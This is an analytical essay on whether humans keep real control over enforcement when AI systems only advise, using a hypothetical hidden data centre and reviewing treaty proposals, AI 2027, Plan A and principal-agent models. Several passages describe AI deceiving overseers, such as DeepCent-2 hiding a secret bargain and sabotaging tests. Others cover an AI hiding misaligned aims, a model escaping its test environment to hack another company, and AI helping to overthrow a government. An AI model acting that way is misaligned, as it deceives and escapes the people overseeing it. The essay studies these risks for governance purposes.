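# Keeping Enforcement in Human Hands While AI Advises

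## What it means for AI to advise and people to enforce

In some proposals for getting safely through the development of very powerful AI, AI systems do the research, watch for dangerous activity and interpret the evidence, while only people decide on and carry out enforcement. Enforcement means making others comply by force or the threat of it, such as by inspecting a site against its owner's will, seizing equipment, making arrests, cutting power, committing sabotage or launching military strikes. A proposal like this is an advice-only plan. Its appeal is that people choose whether to use force, but they might know little about the situation beyond what AI systems had told them, and might have to choose quickly.

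### A hidden data centre

Suppose a group of states has agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models. The AI system that watches for violations reports an undeclared data centre inside a disused mine. It estimates a 90% chance that the chips there are training a forbidden model, and it predicts that the training will finish in six days. A gas plant beside the mine supplies the electricity. Officials can have the plant shut down, by force if the host government refuses, or wait for more evidence.

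The scene is invented, but researchers take its elements seriously. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes underground data centres in mines or dug-out cavities, with off-grid power and construction disguised as mining. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that training also leaves a mark on the electricity supply. The chips alternate about once a second between heavy computing and low-power communication, which produces a narrow line in the spectrum of the power draw. Gargiulo and Kulp could tell training from other work with 97% accuracy using a probe clamped around the cables that feed a single processor. Doing the same from the meter of a whole facility is harder. An operator can defeat the method by varying the work wildly, though in small-scale training this took 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same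 result.

Five separate functions lie behind the report on the mine and whatever follows it.

| Function | In the case of the mine | Who does it under an advice-only plan |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Finding out how training shows up in a power reading, and building a detector | AI |
| Monitoring | Collecting meter readings, infrared images and suppliers' records | AI |
| Analysis | Concluding that the mine holds a data centre, that a forbidden model is in training and that six days remain | AI |
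| Decision | Choosing to shut the gas plant, to demand an inspection or to wait | People |
| Use of force | Shutting the plant against the host's will | People |

Most of this division dates back at least to Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who sorted the functions a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it. Research needs its own row because an AI system may have invented the detector. A mistake in the method would then affect every later step, even if nobody misread anything.

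It also helps to separate monitoring from analysis. A second person can look at an infrared image of an oddly warm hillside. "Six days remain" is a conclusion, and an official who doubts it has to know how the system reached it. Inspectors could visit the site to check, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats satellite and aerial images as most useful in combination with inspections of suspect sites. But if the host refuses, inspecting anyway is an act of enforcement. Officials would then be deciding whether to use force to check the report, with the report as their main reason for doing so.

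### Why ending the danger might take force

The aim of all this watching is a stable exit, which is a lasting end to the dangerous period of AI development. After it, no one could cause catastrophe by racing ahead with AI or misusing it. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* calls a similar idea an "endgame", and asks anyone who proposes one to give a plausible strategy for reaching it. As precedents, it cites proposals made soon after the invention of the nuclear bomb for an international moratorium on nuclear development and for a monopoly that one country would enforce alone. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also includes ending the period of acute risk among the minimal goals that AI systems should pursue, even after people have put those systems in charge.

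An exit from the AI race needs enforcement even if everyone can see what everyone else is doing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates verification, which supplies information about the other parties, from enforcement, which changes what a party gains by cheating. To use made-up numbers, suppose a government values the lead from a covert AI project at 10 and thinks it has an even chance of getting caught. If getting caught has no consequences, the project is still worth 10. If getting caught means losing the lead and incurring a penalty of 15, the project is worth half of 10 minus half of 15, or −2.5, and the government does better to comply. Information alone helps when a government would cheat only for fear that its rival was cheating, but it does much less to deter a government that simply wants the lead.

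*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, names two such threats: countries that never join, and members that run covert projects. It adds that leaders who suspect a covert project may consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) themselves. So if the officials looking at the mine do nothing and the report is right, other members have less reason to keep complying.

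Enforcement may also get harder over time. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to break an agreement must come under control. They divide the work into preventing uncontrolled acquisition of resources, detecting capacity outside the control regime and preventing escape from that regime, and they find that existing proposals concentrate on escape. The mine is a detection problem. The computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall, so more actors could become able to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" at which a given policy stops working. *Against racing to AGI* is somewhat more hopeful. It says better algorithms could make monitoring harder, but frontier AI may still require large clusters of chips, which are relatively easy to watch.

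How much force an exit takes depends on its design. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises a proposal called Plan A, which would let the United States and China each hold kill switches over computing capacity that the other builds after the deal. Another option is to put the new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. Both sides would have accepted this use of force in advance, which makes it much less frightening than an air strike. Somebody would still have to decide, based on some evidence, that the deal had broken down.

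### Holding the right to decide

In the case of the mine, the officials have formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and economists have formally modelled how one party can hold it while another holds the right to decide. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) describe how, in research teams, an actor that controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without any right of approval. They argue that a person's approval has substance only if that person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override the recommendation or pass it upwards. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial". Unlike a research team, which can often repeat an experiment it doubts, the officials get only one set of six days.

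In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a related distinction in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position to take over or do grave harm, so people are relying on them not to. A decision handoff lets AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still approves them.

Kokotajlo gives programming as a small-scale example. Someone who lets Anthropic's coding assistant write most of a program is trusting the model, since it could have planted security holes without the person noticing. The person also hands over decisions once they stop thinking about how to organise the program and accept each suggestion with a keystroke unless it is obviously absurd.

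*AI 2027* provides the large example. By September 2027 in that story, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 help with their own network security, advise the company's leaders and are designing their successor. If Agent-4 is disloyal, it may well end up controlling the world, so the trust handoff has happened even though human executives still give orders. In another branch, in July 2028, a system named Safer-4 obeys a human oversight committee but negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart by itself. The committee doesn't object because each time it did so in the past, the system patiently explained why the members were mistaken and they agreed, so objecting had only wasted time.

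Nobody overrules the committee, and Kokotajlo's definition does not require anyone to, because its test is about prediction. If a child king trusts his grand vizier to run the kingdom, the king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind.

By this test, an advice-only plan rules out a decision handoff on paper, at least for the use of force, but it doesn't obviously rule out a trust handoff (Kokotajlo expects leaders to hand over trust too early and decisions too late). An AI system that writes reports for people who command armed force could do grave harm by writing false ones, even if it controlled no weapons.

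A commenter on the post questioned this point with the example of a president who makes every decision personally but bases them all on briefings and analyses from Agent-4. The commenter suggested calling this an "epistemic handoff" and thought it felt a lot like "decision handoff in disguise".

That seems half right. If two presidents, one cautious and one aggressive, get the same briefing on the mine and choose differently, then it still matters who holds the office. But if one president would choose differently given a different briefing, and has no way to tell which briefing is true, then whoever writes the briefings can get either result. The president's values can affect the decision even while the adviser, by choosing the facts, determines where those values lead. Leaders have always depended on other people's reports, and nobody concludes that intelligence agencies therefore govern.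 But a leader can often check one agency against another, or against a newspaper or an ambassador. An epistemic handoff is most worrying where those other sources have disappeared or now rely on the same AI.

Another commenter, Onni, objected to the vocabulary. Onni argued that without a line between trust handoff and its absence, nobody can show that a prediction of one at a given date was wrong. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all decided to, yet it would be odd to say the shareholders had "handed off trust" to them. Onni also saw a risk of a bait and switch, in which someone defends the mild claim that AI systems running an economy could take over if they all suddenly coordinated, then treats it as proof that a very risky handover is inevitable. Onni thought it more natural to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how far power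 is concentrated in one AI. A reply in the thread said the concepts are falsifiable, though it would be nice if they were easier to measure.

Onni has a point, at least about dates, because few officials will ever pick a day to hand over trust. To judge an advice-only plan, it is more useful to ask what a person in the officials' position would need to be in control, and then see whether the officials have it.

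### When control is meaningful

People debating autonomous weapons have discussed this question for over a decade under the name "meaningful human control". Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no generally accepted definition. The philosophical account they draw on most is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which begins by arguing that being "in the loop" is not enough. A person whose task is to push a button whenever a light goes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence anything important.

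Their account has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires that the whole system, people and machines together, respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For example, a viewer leaves a Wimbledon final for coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's match. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so it isn't knowledge.

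In the mine case, tracking depends on whether the system would have reported something else if the tunnels had held a cryptocurrency operation. It also depends on whether the order would respond to the officials' reasons, such as by changing if the gas plant turned out to supply a hospital and they thought this mattered.

The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Drunk drivers are responsible for crashes they were in no state to avoid, because they chose earlier to drink. Similarly, a pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to find out beforehand whether it will let him do what he should, though he also depends on its engineers and inspectors. The officials have a similar duty, and they must meet it well before the morning of the report.

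On this account, the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of legislators rather than those of the official operating it. A machine that cut the power with no official involved might therefore qualify, if it faithfully followed the reasons of the people who set it up. Other writers whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, including Asaro, require a human decision close in time to each attack. An advice-only plan depends on people's decisions at the time for its safety, so it needs the stricter standard. The person deciding must have the information, time and power to refuse, so that their own reasons change the outcome.

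That standard comes down to three conditions, each open to testing.

- The officials must have information that they can check, which takes evidence whose errors do not come from the same source as the errors of the advice. One could slip false reports into an exercise and count how many the officials catch.
- They must have time to use it. Liu and Xu quote a definition by Boardman and Butcher that already includes this, as informed choices "within adequate timeframes". For the mine, the test is whether confirming, deciding and acting fit into six days.
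- They must have a lasting power to refuse, so that a "no" holds, and would still hold years later, when the institutions have grown used to saying yes. This is the hardest to test from records, since a committee that approves everything may be idle or may simply be getting good advice. It helps to look at what happened on the occasions when somebody did refuse.

There are three positions on whether an advice-only plan can meet these conditions and what to do if it can't. The first is that human enforcement is a real safeguard, because an AI system that can only advise must still get people to act. The second is that it would be a safeguard in name only, because people who have little time and depend on AI for their knowledge will do what it recommends. The third is that AI systems should do the enforcing themselves, either immediately or after they have earned enough trust.

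## The case for keeping force in human hands

The view that human enforcement is a real safeguard grew out of an older idea, held by some researchers, that AI systems should answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Supporters and critics had worked out much of the argument by 2012, long before anyone drafted a treaty on superintelligence.

### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied oracles, their term for AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They reviewed ways to confine an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. People act on answers, so a system that understood its questioners well enough might talk them into releasing it.

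Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a more everyday version the same year in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. Google Maps finds a better route than most drivers could, displays it, and leaves the driver free to ignore it. In Karnofsky's terms, an agent calculates which action would best serve some goal and then takes it, while a tool makes the same calculation and summarises it for the user, along with the likely effects and the next-best options. Karnofsky thought the institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected this difference.

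Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that summarizing a plan looks easy in route-finding because drivers mostly care how long a route takes. A plan to cure a disease has too many consequences to list, and a program can report the important ones only if it already has a model of what people find important. The report on the mine has the same problem, because it could be entirely true and still leave out the hospital that depends on the gas plant.

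Yoshua Bengio and colleagues returned to the idea in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), with a design they call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that would explain the available observations, and another answers questions using those theories. Both are meant to express uncertainty, so an answer about the mine would give probabilities for several explanations instead of one confident account. The system would have no goals of its own, and so no reason to manipulate its readers. It is an open question whether anyone can train a very capable system that stays like this. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a use that goes beyond advising, as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when the estimated risk of harm is too high.

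The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a similar policy in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Aguirre would bar AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable all at once, but continue developing "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of the three. To keep such tools under control, Aguirre proposes in the chapter *Engineering the future* that people stay central to what the system does and not delegate key decisions. Where a system does act by itself, its makers would have to guarantee its limits, quantify the probability of failure and justify the figure. Aguirre thinks automating life-and-death decisions is likely to break moral or legal rules, and considers current AI too untrustworthy for weapons and command systems. Aguirre is unsure whether people could manage even the permitted tools.

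### Who does what in two treaty plans

Two recent plans settle, at least in outline, who would impose sanctions on a violator or destroy its computers, a question the writers discussed above did not have to answer.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives AI no part in running the agreement in its main text. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips by combining supply-chain records, power readings, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took,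 would be illegal, and coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, governs the agreement. Member states enforce it, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and escalating if necessary to other means of disrupting a project. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the agreement, said these means could include destroying infrastructure.

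People do the monitoring and analysis under this plan as well as the enforcing, so it isn't an advice-only plan. The MIRI researchers' reasons appear in their reply to people who want AI to solve the safety problem. Early human-level systems may be neither aligned (reliably pursuing what their makers intend) nor controllable, and more capable ones would be more useful but also more dangerous. The same doubt would apply to an AI that monitored the treaty. The agreement would also halt progress before AI could automate AI research, so the highly capable adviser of an advice-only plan would never legally exist. Existing models would remain available, though, and an intelligence analyst could presumably still use one.

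Human inspectors can do all this only if research stops too. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection, and inspectors would be looking for ordinary computers.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, instead tells a year-by-year story of what Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead and colleagues think governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the role of AI changes a good deal over that time.

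At first, people do most of the enforcement. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that auditors from each country inspect the other's data centres and chip factories with monitoring hardware, while older chips are found through customer records. Each country regulates its own companies, and disputes go to the countries' leaders. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release, which would undermine safety tests done beforehand. Chinese regulators are unconcerned, but American regulators want a ban. The US president phones Xi Jinping, and after some threats and yelling, Xi agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too.

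*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, quotes this scene and objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes short of wrecking each other's computers. A member of the Plan A team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through case by case would still be a great improvement on the present. The critic is probably right that governments would want a clearer procedure before signing. But the scene does at least show people arguing about a decision and then making it for their own reasons.

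The two states also hold the means of force, since each can reach the data centres the other has built abroad. America's are in Mongolia and China's are in Canada. If the deal collapses, each owner destroys its own machines rather than let its rival seize them, which the scenario calls "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" (*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that sites further from the rival would make a real war over them more likely, or tempt both sides not to bother.

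By the mid-2030s, Plan A looks much more like an advice-only plan. Development pauses at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Huge numbers of these systems work on safety research, and AI forecasters advise politicians and voters. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each one and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Leaders still make policy, and states can still destroy each other's computers.

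The roles reverse around 2040, once people are very certain that AI is aligned and hand it what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents still run day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses any president who attempts a coup or tries to launch them for no reason.

| Plan and period | Monitoring and research | Policy decisions | Last word on force |
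|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Inspectors, police, intelligence agencies and human researchers | Executive Council and member states | Member states |
| Plan A, first years | Auditors from both countries, using monitoring hardware | National regulators, then presidents | The two states |
| Plan A, mid-2030s | AI does much of the safety research and watches other AI; people take the suspicious cases | Regulators and presidents, with AI forecasters advising | The two states |
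| Plan A, from about 2040 | AI, which goes on to develop superintelligence | Human governments | AI |

Plan A seems not fully committed to that last row. It confines the handover to an epilogue, and *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, notes that the plan avoids calling the handover wise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, writes that the Plan A team would prefer a slower handoff. Both the team and the MIRI researchers want humans to command force during the most dangerous years, but Plan A treats this as temporary, whereas the MIRI researchers give no date or condition for ending it.

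### A refusal can be taken back

An official who rejects a recommendation can accept it later, but nobody can undo the bombing of a data centre. A human veto is therefore worth having even when the person is less accurate than the AI, within limits that can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI recommends force 100 times and is wrong 10 times. Officials reject half of the wrong recommendations and a tenth of the right ones, so their review prevents 5 wrongful attacks and leaves 9 real violations unanswered. The review does more good than harm if a wrongful attack is more than 1.8 times as damaging as an unanswered violation. In general, let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that officials reject, and *r* the share of right ones that they reject. If a wrongful attack does harm *H* and an unanswered violation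 does harm *M*, the review does more good than harm when *qcH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*rM*.

That test is often easy to pass. Refusing usually causes a delay, during which inspectors can look again, so *M* is small. The MIRI agreement takes advantage of this by escalating from diplomacy to disruption. At the mine, *M* is small on the first day but enormous on the seventh, after the forbidden model has finished training. The argument therefore favours people most strongly when violations are slow and the proposed force is irreversible. It is much weaker for brief, reversible measures, such as cutting the power to an empty building for an afternoon.

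The veto's value also depends on whether the officials can tell good recommendations from bad ones. If they can't, they refuse both kinds at the same rate, and *c* equals *r*. With 10 wrong recommendations in 100, the veto then helps only if a wrongful attack is more than nine times as damaging as an unanswered violation, and in that case the officials would do better to ignore the AI altogether. Karnofsky's analogy doesn't hold for such officials, because the driver who overrules the map can see that the bridge is out.

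A veto also doesn't help if the AI never mentions the mine, through error or by design, because officials can only veto recommendations they receive. Protection against a false all-clear has to come from people who investigate without a prompt from the AI, as the MIRI agreement's inspectors would.

### An order that many people must carry out

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) also supports keeping force in human hands, but its concern is the leader more than the AI. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person. It could also have secret loyalties, which each generation of systems builds into the next until a compromised one reaches the armed forces. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tensions with a rival lead officials to rush to buy robot soldiers trained to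 obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots follow illegal orders.

*Liberty by Design* makes a similar argument and adds that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order. That claim is too hopeful as a general rule. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and sent his army in under other officers. Forethought itself notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the military from intervening. A refusal stops an order only if enough others join it. But leaders who expect refusals have to plan around them, which takes time and risks a leak. They wouldn't need to do this with obedient machines.

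If this is the reason for keeping force in human hands, it matters how many people must take part in using it. Letting one official release a fleet of automated weapons alone fits the wording of an advice-only plan but provides almost none of the protection. At the mine, it matters whether shutting the gas plant takes engineers, soldiers and a local commander, or one person with remote access to the controls.

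Plan A's kill switches and exposed data centres make its use of force bloodless, but they also mean that fewer people have to agree to it. The critic of the deal imagines Chinese leaders worrying that an unstable American president might set off the mutual destruction for no good reason. A slower method that involved more people would ease that worry but give a violator more time to finish.

Even a long chain of people is a weak check if they all rely on one account of the facts. Soldiers who wouldn't help their president stage a coup might well help to destroy what a briefing described as an illegal superintelligence project, and they would have no reason to object even if the briefing was false. Forethought also warns that a leader with exclusive access to very capable AI could use it to plan a traditional coup, write the propaganda and find weaknesses in the constitution, none of which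 requires the AI to have weapons. Forethought's remedies include buying military AI from several independent providers and sharing advanced systems widely. These measures would be just as useful for AI that only gives advice, since a general who doubted one briefing could get another from a different system.

### Someone to answer for it

A person who orders an attack can lose office or go to prison for it, so they have good reason to check the evidence carefully first. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that no one could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon, because its programmers didn't choose the act, its commander couldn't have predicted it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Keeping a person in command is meant to ensure that someone can fairly be held responsible.

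Responsibility is useful between governments too. When the American president objects to Chinese research in Plan A, the president can phone somebody who can make a promise and will face some consequences for breaking it. States might one day make deals through AI negotiators, but they have centuries of practice at holding each other's leaders to account, though they sometimes do it badly.

But blaming someone improves decisions only if that person could have decided better. Suppose the officials at the mine get an estimate of 90% that they can't examine, act on it, and turn out to be wrong. Punishing them would mainly teach their successors to protect themselves, most easily by following the AI and keeping a copy of its recommendation. An official who overruled a correct warning would look far worse at an inquiry than one who accepted a mistaken one, so responsibility can make people more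 deferential to the AI. And if a missed violation leads to a catastrophe, there may be no inquiry.

Aguirre's demand for a guarantee would help somewhat. If the system's makers had to show in advance how often its 90% estimates came true, officials could better judge those estimates, and the makers would be accountable for their claim. This would shift part of the responsibility to people who had more time to think. But having someone to blame is probably the weakest reason for human command if the goal is to prevent catastrophe. The argument is mainly moral, and a person could accept it even if machines made fewer mistakes.

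### What an unarmed adviser could still do

An AI that controls missiles could do terrible harm in a single step, while an AI that only advises has to get somebody else to act. Its story must fit whatever else that person knows, and it leaves a written record that others may examine later. In Kokotajlo's terms, people are still handing over trust, but a treacherous adviser has more chances to get caught.

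Plan A tries to rely on this as little as possible. Its mid-2030s safety case rests on control, meaning measures that should work even if the AI is hostile. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model's weights (its internal settings) would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. Human and AI testers keep attacking the defences. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned systems under extreme confinement to see what they do. Alexander says none of these measures would contain a true superintelligence, so the plan pauses before building one.

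There is already some evidence that an unarmed AI may be able to get weapons. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses an incident in which an OpenAI model, looking for an answer key, used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hack another company. An AI adviser with similar skills and a network connection might not stay unarmed for long, whatever its permissions. Kokotajlo also warns that a capable misaligned system might hide its aims until it no longer had to, so years of good behaviour under guard would be weaker evidence of its trustworthiness than they seemed.

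Stronger containment helps prevent escape, but it can't block harmful advice. Frontier models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so a slow connection can stop someone from stealing them. But even a slow connection can carry a 15-character message like "Six days remain", which does harm if it is false and officials believe it. That channel has to stay open for the adviser to be useful.

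People would need to trust an AI adviser less than an AI commander. They would have to be sure that it was honest and accurate about things they couldn't easily see for themselves, but not that it would use an army well. They can test this narrower requirement to some extent by asking questions they already know the answers to, though testing gets harder if the system can tell which questions those are.

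### Whether tools would stay tools

The best-known objection is that nobody will be content with advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. Waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive. Agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that chooses what to look at, what to compute and which experiments to run learns more than one that only analyses what it is given.

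This has held up very well as a prediction about the market. AI systems that write and run software by themselves spread rapidly in early 2026, and few of their users wanted to go back to copying suggestions by hand. That is a serious problem for any plan that depends on AI only answering questions.

An advice-only plan can concede much of this. The system watching for hidden data centres could be an agent that decides which satellite images to order, follows up odd purchases of transformers and writes its own software to compare them. It would gain the advantages in learning that Gwern describes, but it couldn't shut the gas plant. The plan restricts only enforcement, and governments already accept slow procedures there. Police in many countries need a judge's warrant to search a house, though they would find more evidence without one.

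Commercial pressure also matters less where the state is the only lawful customer. A company that insists on human approval for every line of code may go bankrupt, but a government doesn't lose its monopoly on arrests to a faster competitor. A verified treaty could also weaken the race between companies. Plan A would do this by requiring companies to publish their training methods, so that none could keep an advantage for long.

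A government whose rival can identify and strike a target within minutes will find it hard to insist on an hour of deliberation. Forethought expects this kind of military competition to push autonomous systems into armed forces without adequate safeguards. Limits on training wouldn't remove that pressure. To keep people in command, governments would need a separate agreement and a way to check that a rival's officers were really making the decisions.

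## The case that human command would be only nominal

Governments might find a way to check that a rival's officers personally approve every strike, but it would be much harder to check that their approval made any difference. According to the second position, whoever supplies the information makes the decision, and the person who signs the order only makes it official.

The worry that the person in charge might command in name only is older than computers. Economists have shown that, under certain assumptions, something close to this can happen even when the adviser tells the truth and the person in charge reasons perfectly.

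### The amateur and the expert

Early in the twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber described the same problem in states run by trained officials. In the essay *Bureaucracy*, Weber compares the political master to a "dilettante" facing an expert. It hardly matters whether the master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a people that can hold referendums. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued decrees to abolish serfdom, officials dismissed them as an amateur's passing ideas and ignored them.

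An AI under an advice-only plan couldn't obstruct people in that way, because it wouldn't carry out their orders. Weber's remarks about knowledge apply more directly. He says that officials protect their position by keeping what they know secret, and that they resist when a parliament seeks information from its own experts or investigations. In his view, an absolute monarch is in one sense the weakest ruler, since he gets his information only from his officials. A constitutional king can control them better because others criticise their work publicly.

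Officials who enforce an AI treaty might be closer to the absolute monarch. Weber expected the most secrecy in military and foreign affairs, and governments would probably classify much of the evidence about hidden data centres. Few outsiders could then point out that a report was wrong.

But Weber doesn't think that being indispensable makes someone powerful. Slave societies depended on their slaves, but the slaves weren't in charge. So even if nobody could monitor a treaty without AI, it wouldn't follow that AI was running the treaty. It matters more whether the people in command have another source of information. Weber adds that monarchs could easily replace uncooperative officials, because others were always waiting for promotion. An enforcement body could replace its AI too, but first it would have to learn that something was wrong.

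### Two governments approve a treaty

Weber's rulers often wanted something other than what their officials wanted, and failed to get it. The child king in Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs*, by contrast, is content because he trusts his vizier and has no complaint he could put into words. Kokotajlo also compares choosing an AI to a charity's board hiring a chief executive. An honest candidate who obeys every order might still lead the charity in a direction the board would never have chosen, because the candidate has different values or is more willing to take risks.

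In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the happier of its two endings, the Oversight Committee has a great deal of power on paper. Its members are five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. Every member can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so none of them can secretly use it to plot against the rest.

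These rules protect the members from one another but do much less about their dependence on the AI. By April 2028, almost half a million AIs are doing research at 40 times human speed, and the human safety team can't keep up. The new system, Safer-4, passes its tests, and the argument that it is safe seems to hold, but AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the argument.

China has the same problem in a worse form. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and they offer tests that Safer-4 has designed. Chinese leaders have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at China's data centres, since it might have sabotaged the results, but the discussion makes no progress.

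In July the two AIs agree on a secret bargain and a decoy treaty to show the public. Safer-4 accurately reports the whole negotiation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments approve the treaty and start replacing their chips. Two years later, China's AI helps overthrow the Chinese government.

An observer couldn't have told from the two approvals alone which government was in trouble. The Americans did well mainly because their adviser was honest, though they were never certain of its honesty.

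People still decide some things in this story. In February, Safer-3 gives the president three strategies towards China, and the president picks the aggressive one instead of a deal. The committee argues over how much campaign advice the AI should give each party, then settles on equal access, partly because members might otherwise go to the press. Its members understand elections and each other's motives without asking an AI, so the committee can have real authority over that subject and almost none over another.

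The scenario is fiction, and its writers call it a forecast and don't recommend following it. It has had important readers, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but it can't show that a real committee would behave like the fictional one. Economic models can't show that either, though they make it easier to see which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

### How often the adviser would decide

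The terms "formal authority" and "real authority" come from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which builds on Weber. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent looks into the options and recommends one. The projects look alike at first, but at least one would be very bad, so a principal who knows nothing won't pick one at random.

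The principal learns the truth with probability *E*, and the agent learns it with probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the principal knows the truth, the principal picks the best project, whatever the agent recommends.
- If only the agent knows, the principal does best to accept the recommendation, since any other choice would be a guess.
- If neither knows, they do nothing.

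The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose the officials in an advice-only plan learn the truth for themselves 10% of the time (*E* = 0.1) and their AI adviser learns it 90% of the time (*e* = 0.9). The adviser then decides in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of cases, even though the officials could refuse its advice every time. The officials decide in 10%, and in the other 9% nobody knows enough to propose anything.

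Whether this is bad for the officials depends on how well the adviser's aims match theirs. Let *a* be how much the adviser's favourite option is worth to them, as a share of what their own best option is worth. Ignoring the cost of gathering information, they can expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*ea* of the best possible result. If *a* is 0.9, they get 83% of it. If *a* is 0.3, they get 34%, which is much better than the 10% they would get alone. So officials can sensibly approve nearly everything even when the adviser's aims are quite different from theirs, and telling them to be more sceptical might not change much.

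As the adviser improves, the officials also have less reason to investigate. If they learn the truth instead of relying on the adviser, they gain 1 − *ae* of the best possible result. That is 19% when *a* and *e* are both 0.9, but only about 2% when both are 0.99. If investigating takes as much work as before, they will do it less often, so *E* falls and the adviser decides more often, even though nobody has been careless. Aghion and Tirole find that overwork and urgent decisions have a similar effect.

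In a company, this loss of control encourages subordinates to put more effort into finding good projects, because the boss is less likely to overrule them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm should leave its bosses somewhat overloaded. An AI monitoring system probably doesn't need that encouragement, so under an advice-only plan humans could lose control without getting much in return.

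The model also provides a motive for the secrecy of Weber's officials. An agent gains from helping the principal become better informed only if the principal's favourite project would give the agent more than a share *e* of what the agent's own favourite would. This share rises with the agent's ability. When *e* is 0.9, the principal's favourite must be worth more than 90% as much to the agent as its own. This applies to an AI only if the AI has aims of its own, but in that case greater ability would make it less likely to share information.

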